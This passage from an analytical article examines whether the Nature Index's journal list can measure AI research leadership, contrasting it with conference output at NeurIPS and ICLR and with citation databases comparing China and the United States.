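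Chinese media mostly put China's strengths first. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) based its headline on the number of papers, but reported the American lead in citations further down, with both percentages. China Daily (2025) mentioned that the United States led in citations, then gave China's 40.2% as a share of the "global total" without explaining that the figure covered only certain journals. Jiemian's *New white paper maps 7 research fields, 28 directions in scientific AI* (2025) reported China's lead in patents, policy documents and clinical trials, but left out the American lead in journals.

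### The overall ranking and DeepSeek

Some coverage used the index's overall ranking as evidence about AI. IntelliNews' *China overtakes US to become world's R&D research leader* described the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek as equal to ChatGPT at a fraction of the development cost. It then gave China's and the United States' overall Shares for 2024 as part of the same story of Chinese technological success. Its headline also credited cuts to American research under Donald Trump, although the 2024 data predate his second term.

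DeepSeek's success and China's index total may have common causes, such as the large number of scientists and engineers that Chinese universities train. But readers can learn almost nothing about AI from the total alone, because Yu and Jin counted only 3.57% of the publications in these journals as AI-related. Digital Science also treated DeepSeek as a sign of a wider shift, but presented it alongside data on AI papers. IntelliNews relied on a total made up mostly of chemistry, physics, biology and medicine, while the index's most recent AI supplement had ranked the United States first.

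## Whether a journal list can measure AI research

### Why AI researchers publish at conferences

Machine learning researchers usually publish their finished work as conference papers, whereas in most sciences a conference talk previews a later journal article. They send full papers to a few annual meetings, where reviewers reject most of them, and many accepted papers never appear in a journal. The best-known meetings are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which cover machine learning in general, and CVPR, which covers computer vision.

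The usual explanation for why AI researchers publish at conferences is that they are faster than journals. Papers submitted to NeurIPS in May 2025 received a decision in September, and those accepted were presented in December, whereas journal review has no fixed end and can take more than a year. Conferences have since become prestigious too. The China Computer Federation, a professional society, grades them on the same scale as journals, and *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the federation's top grade as one of its measures of research quality.

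These meetings are now very large. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) says that growth has fundamentally reshaped how NeurIPS operates. *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, from Ben's Bites, reports that WIRED analysed 5,290 papers from the 2025 meeting and 4,497 from the year before. Those 9,787 papers equal nearly half the number of AI-related articles that Yu and Jin found in the index's journals over ten years.

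Machine learning has respected journals, such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, but even they partly depend on conferences for an audience. IntuitionLabs reports that NeurIPS 2025 gave poster space to 34 papers from two journals, including that one.

### The one conference on the list

Until June 2026, the Nature Index tracked no conferences, and none of its 145 journals specialised in machine learning. The 2026 expansion added one conference, the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS), though Springer Nature's announcement didn't name it.

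In December 2025, Nature Research Intelligence's *Nature Index looks to expand into applied sciences* proposed IROS in a list of 25 titles, seven of which the index already covered. The other 18 all appear among the 178 titles in *暨南大学自然指数分析报告（第5期）* (2026), a report by Jinan University in Guangzhou on its own standing in the index. IROS is the only conference among the 178. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and CVPR are missing, as are the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and Springer Nature's own *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

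IROS does publish some machine learning research. Its 2022 meeting accepted 1,908 papers, and the most common keywords in the *IROS2022 PaperList* on GitHub were motion and path planning (153 papers), reinforcement learning (145) and localization (123). But it is a robotics meeting, and not every computer scientist would put it in the top tier. IROS held an A in the 2023 round of CORE, a ranking of computing conferences, and Rozlivek applied to have it raised to A* in *Submission data for 2023 CORE conference ranking process*. At its 2022 size, IROS would supply about 1.5% of the articles in the expanded index.

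Springer Nature doesn't appear to have said why it left out NeurIPS and similar conferences. Size can't be the reason, because *Nature Communications* contributed about 10,200 articles in one twelve-month window, nearly twice as many papers as NeurIPS 2025. The index also has a way of handling very large publications: for three *Physical Review* journals, it counts only letters and articles that the editors have singled out. It could likewise count only the small fraction of NeurIPS papers that the organisers choose for talks.

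The most likely reason NeurIPS was left out is the survey of researchers that guided the expansion. If few of them worked in machine learning, few would have named it. The titles that were added are concentrated in energy, materials and the environment, which fits this explanation.

### From the index to AI leadership

The argument that China leads the index, and therefore leads in AI research, needs three premises:

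1. The listed journals carry a fair sample of the best AI research.
2. They sample Chinese and American AI research equally well.
3. A country's Share in them tracks the quality of its AI research.

Four famous papers make a useful test.

| Paper | What it introduced | Venue | Total Share | Where the authors mostly worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | A way to train much deeper neural networks | CVPR 2016 | 0 | Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing |
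| Transformer | The architecture behind today's language models | NeurIPS 2017 | 0 | Google, in the United States |
| AlphaFold 2 | Accurate prediction of protein structures | *Nature*, 2021 | 1 | Google DeepMind, in London |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A language model trained to reason by reinforcement learning | *Nature*, 2025 | 1 | DeepSeek, in China |

The index clearly does not sample the best work fairly. ResNet and the Transformer are among the most influential AI papers, but the index counts neither because of where they appeared. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it described only in a technical report. The R1 paper earns China a full point and the V3 report earns it none, although DeepSeek wrote both within about a month. R1 had also been public for eight months before *Nature* published it.

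The same gap appears within a single university, Jinan. Of the 506 papers the university credits to its own staff in the year to February 2026, the school of environment and climate contributed to 100, and the school of intelligent science and engineering, which houses the AI programme, contributed to one. The second school may be small and publish little. But a university that judged its departments by the index would have almost no way to recognise good AI research.

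A journal list also misses much of companies' work, which never reaches any journal or conference. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training data from its 2023 report on the model. The work companies do publish tends to be influential. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counts 4,641 AI articles from Microsoft between 2019 and 2024, with an average of 105 citations each, and 3,663 from Alibaba, with an average of 62. Both averages are far above those for the United States and China as a whole. Every measure based on papers, including the Nature Index, misses unpublished work. These measures probably understate US research as a result, because leading American laboratories keep more of their methods secret than DeepSeek or Alibaba do.

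Equal sampling fails too, because the two countries specialise in different kinds of AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives each country's share of English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. In AI as a whole, 14% had an American author and 25% a Chinese one. In AI applied to medicine, the American share was higher, at 21% to China's 15%. In autonomy, which includes self-driving technology and systems of several cooperating agents, the shares were almost level, at 18% for the US and 19% for China.

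A list with more than 60 medical journals therefore includes a lot of medical AI, where American researchers do relatively well. That advantage has little to do with who does better AI research.

Share doesn't measure a paper's quality. AlphaFold 2 and a routine materials paper that uses a neural network to sort images each earn a total Share of 1. Averages over thousands of papers could still be informative if better research systems placed more papers in these journals, but that link weakens when universities target the listed journals. Jinan University's report compares the university's Share in each subject with that of four others and recommends more investment in the social sciences, where Jinan had only seven papers. That may be sensible, but a resulting rise in Share would be weak evidence about the quality of the university's AI research.

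### The case for counting applied AI

Defenders of the index can reply that it captures AI applied to science, which may be the part that matters most. AlphaFold 2 changed biology and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Counting NeurIPS papers on training methods would reveal very little about which country's biologists and chemists make the best use of AI, so that comparison should draw on the journals those scientists respect.

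This is a good reply, and it raises a question that the index is well suited to answer. But it isn't enough to support the argument about China. By ETO's count, AI applied to medicine makes up only about 10% of English-language AI research, and even with the other sciences added, much of the field is left out. The bigger problem is that the United States ranks first in the index's own tables for this kind of applied work.

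### Measures that include conferences

A journal list is a poor basis for concluding that China leads in AI research, but recent conference data support that conclusion. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed all the papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and found that China had become the largest contributor and that its contribution was growing faster than any other region's.

China's lead was larger still at a global AI conference in spring 2026, probably ICLR. Mainland China and Hong Kong together contributed more than half of the papers and the United States about 32%, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Tsinghua University alone had 332 papers. The Nature Index has no separate entry for Hong Kong, so the combined figure is the fairer comparison with its tables. The headline comes from a social media user's joke that also counted Singapore and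 Chinese-American researchers as Chinese, but the shares don't rely on that count.

Joint papers don't complicate the comparison much, because the American and Chinese totals barely overlap. In the WIRED analysis, only 141 of the 5,290 NeurIPS papers, about 3%, involved collaboration between laboratories in the two countries.

Conference acceptances, like Share, are only a count of papers that passed review. The two countries look closer in awards for the best papers. According to AI World, researchers at Qwen (Alibaba's AI team), Princeton and the University of Washington led three of the best papers at NeurIPS 2025, but three papers are far too few to rank countries.

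Citation databases cover many more papers. Digital Science uses Dimensions. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and divides credit for each paper among its authors' countries. ETO gives full credit to every country with an author on a paper, and leaves out papers that aren't in English. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, tracks narrower fields. Computer Weekly's *China dominates AI and advanced analytics research* reports ASPI's results for advanced data analytics.

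| Source | Measure | Years | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Science | AI papers | 2024 | Equal to the US, UK and EU combined | |
| Digital Science | Citation attention | 2024 | Over 40% | |
| Hung | AI papers | 2025, provisional | 35.9% | 12.0% |
| Hung | "High-impact" AI papers | 2025, provisional | About 48% | About 13–14% |
| ETO | AI articles | 2019–24 | 25% | 14% |
| ETO | Most-cited tenth of AI articles | 2019–24 | 33% | 24% |
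| ETO | Citations per AI article | 2019–24 | 22.3 | 33.9 |
| Computer Weekly, from ASPI | Highly cited papers in advanced data analytics | 2019–23 | 33.2% | 14.4% |

China leads on every row with figures for both countries except citations per article.

### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement is between totals and averages. Min and colleagues use a ratio that separates them. Applied to the most-cited tenth of papers, it is

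ratio = a country's papers in the top tenth ÷ (all its papers × 0.1).

A country whose papers do as well as the world average scores 1. In ETO's figures, 59,577 of China's 459,932 papers are in the top tenth, a ratio of about 1.3. The United States has 43,026 out of 261,681, or about 1.6. So China produces more of the most-cited papers, but an American paper is more likely to be one of them. People who argue about which country is "ahead" often have different measures in mind.

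The sources also define AI very differently. Digital Science counts 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, while ETO's totals imply about 300,000 English-language articles a year, and the 2025 white paper's total was about three times ETO's. A broad definition includes a lot of routine applied work. Hung's definition is narrower and includes papers on language processing or computer vision only if OpenAlex also classifies them as AI or machine learning.

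The figures also cover different periods: Hung's are for 2025 alone, while ETO pools six years in which China's yearly output grew by 119% and America's by 35%. ETO's averages therefore understate China's current position.

Hung's result on high-impact papers is the strongest evidence that China leads on quality, but the paper doesn't define "high-impact". It puts China at about 38 citations per paper by 2025 and the United States at about 15, with China ahead since 2018 or 2019, whereas ETO finds the United States ahead for 2019 to 2024. ETO's citation figures are more believable, because an average of 38 would be extraordinary for papers at most a year old, and Hung elsewhere describes the United States as having the highest citation impact throughout the period. Hung's finding that China has the most high-impact papers is easier to accept, since ETO and ASPI also find China ahead, but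 the size of the lead is doubtful.

Citations from within China may also inflate its totals. Min and colleagues cite earlier research in which the United States kept its advantage in citations from other countries.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a state institute in China, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China. In July 2026 it published its yearly index of AI innovation in 46 countries. The United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026). The gap had narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025. These scores combine research with computing power, investment and industry, so they don't measure research alone. But Li Xiuquan, who heads one of the institute's research centres, said that China still had fewer highly cited papers at top AI conferences than the United States.

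This measure comes closer than any other here to counting the best AI research in the places where AI researchers publish it. Li gave no figure, and an institute that advises the government on technology may have reasons to stress what still needs funding, but a Chinese state body has little reason to invent an American lead.

The United States' lead in highly cited papers is compatible with China's lead in conference papers. China became the largest contributor to NeurIPS only recently, and so many of today's highly cited conference papers date from years when the United States contributed more. If that delay explains the citation gap, the gap should close as papers from 2025 and 2026 gather citations. If it doesn't close, American conference papers are probably more influential on average.
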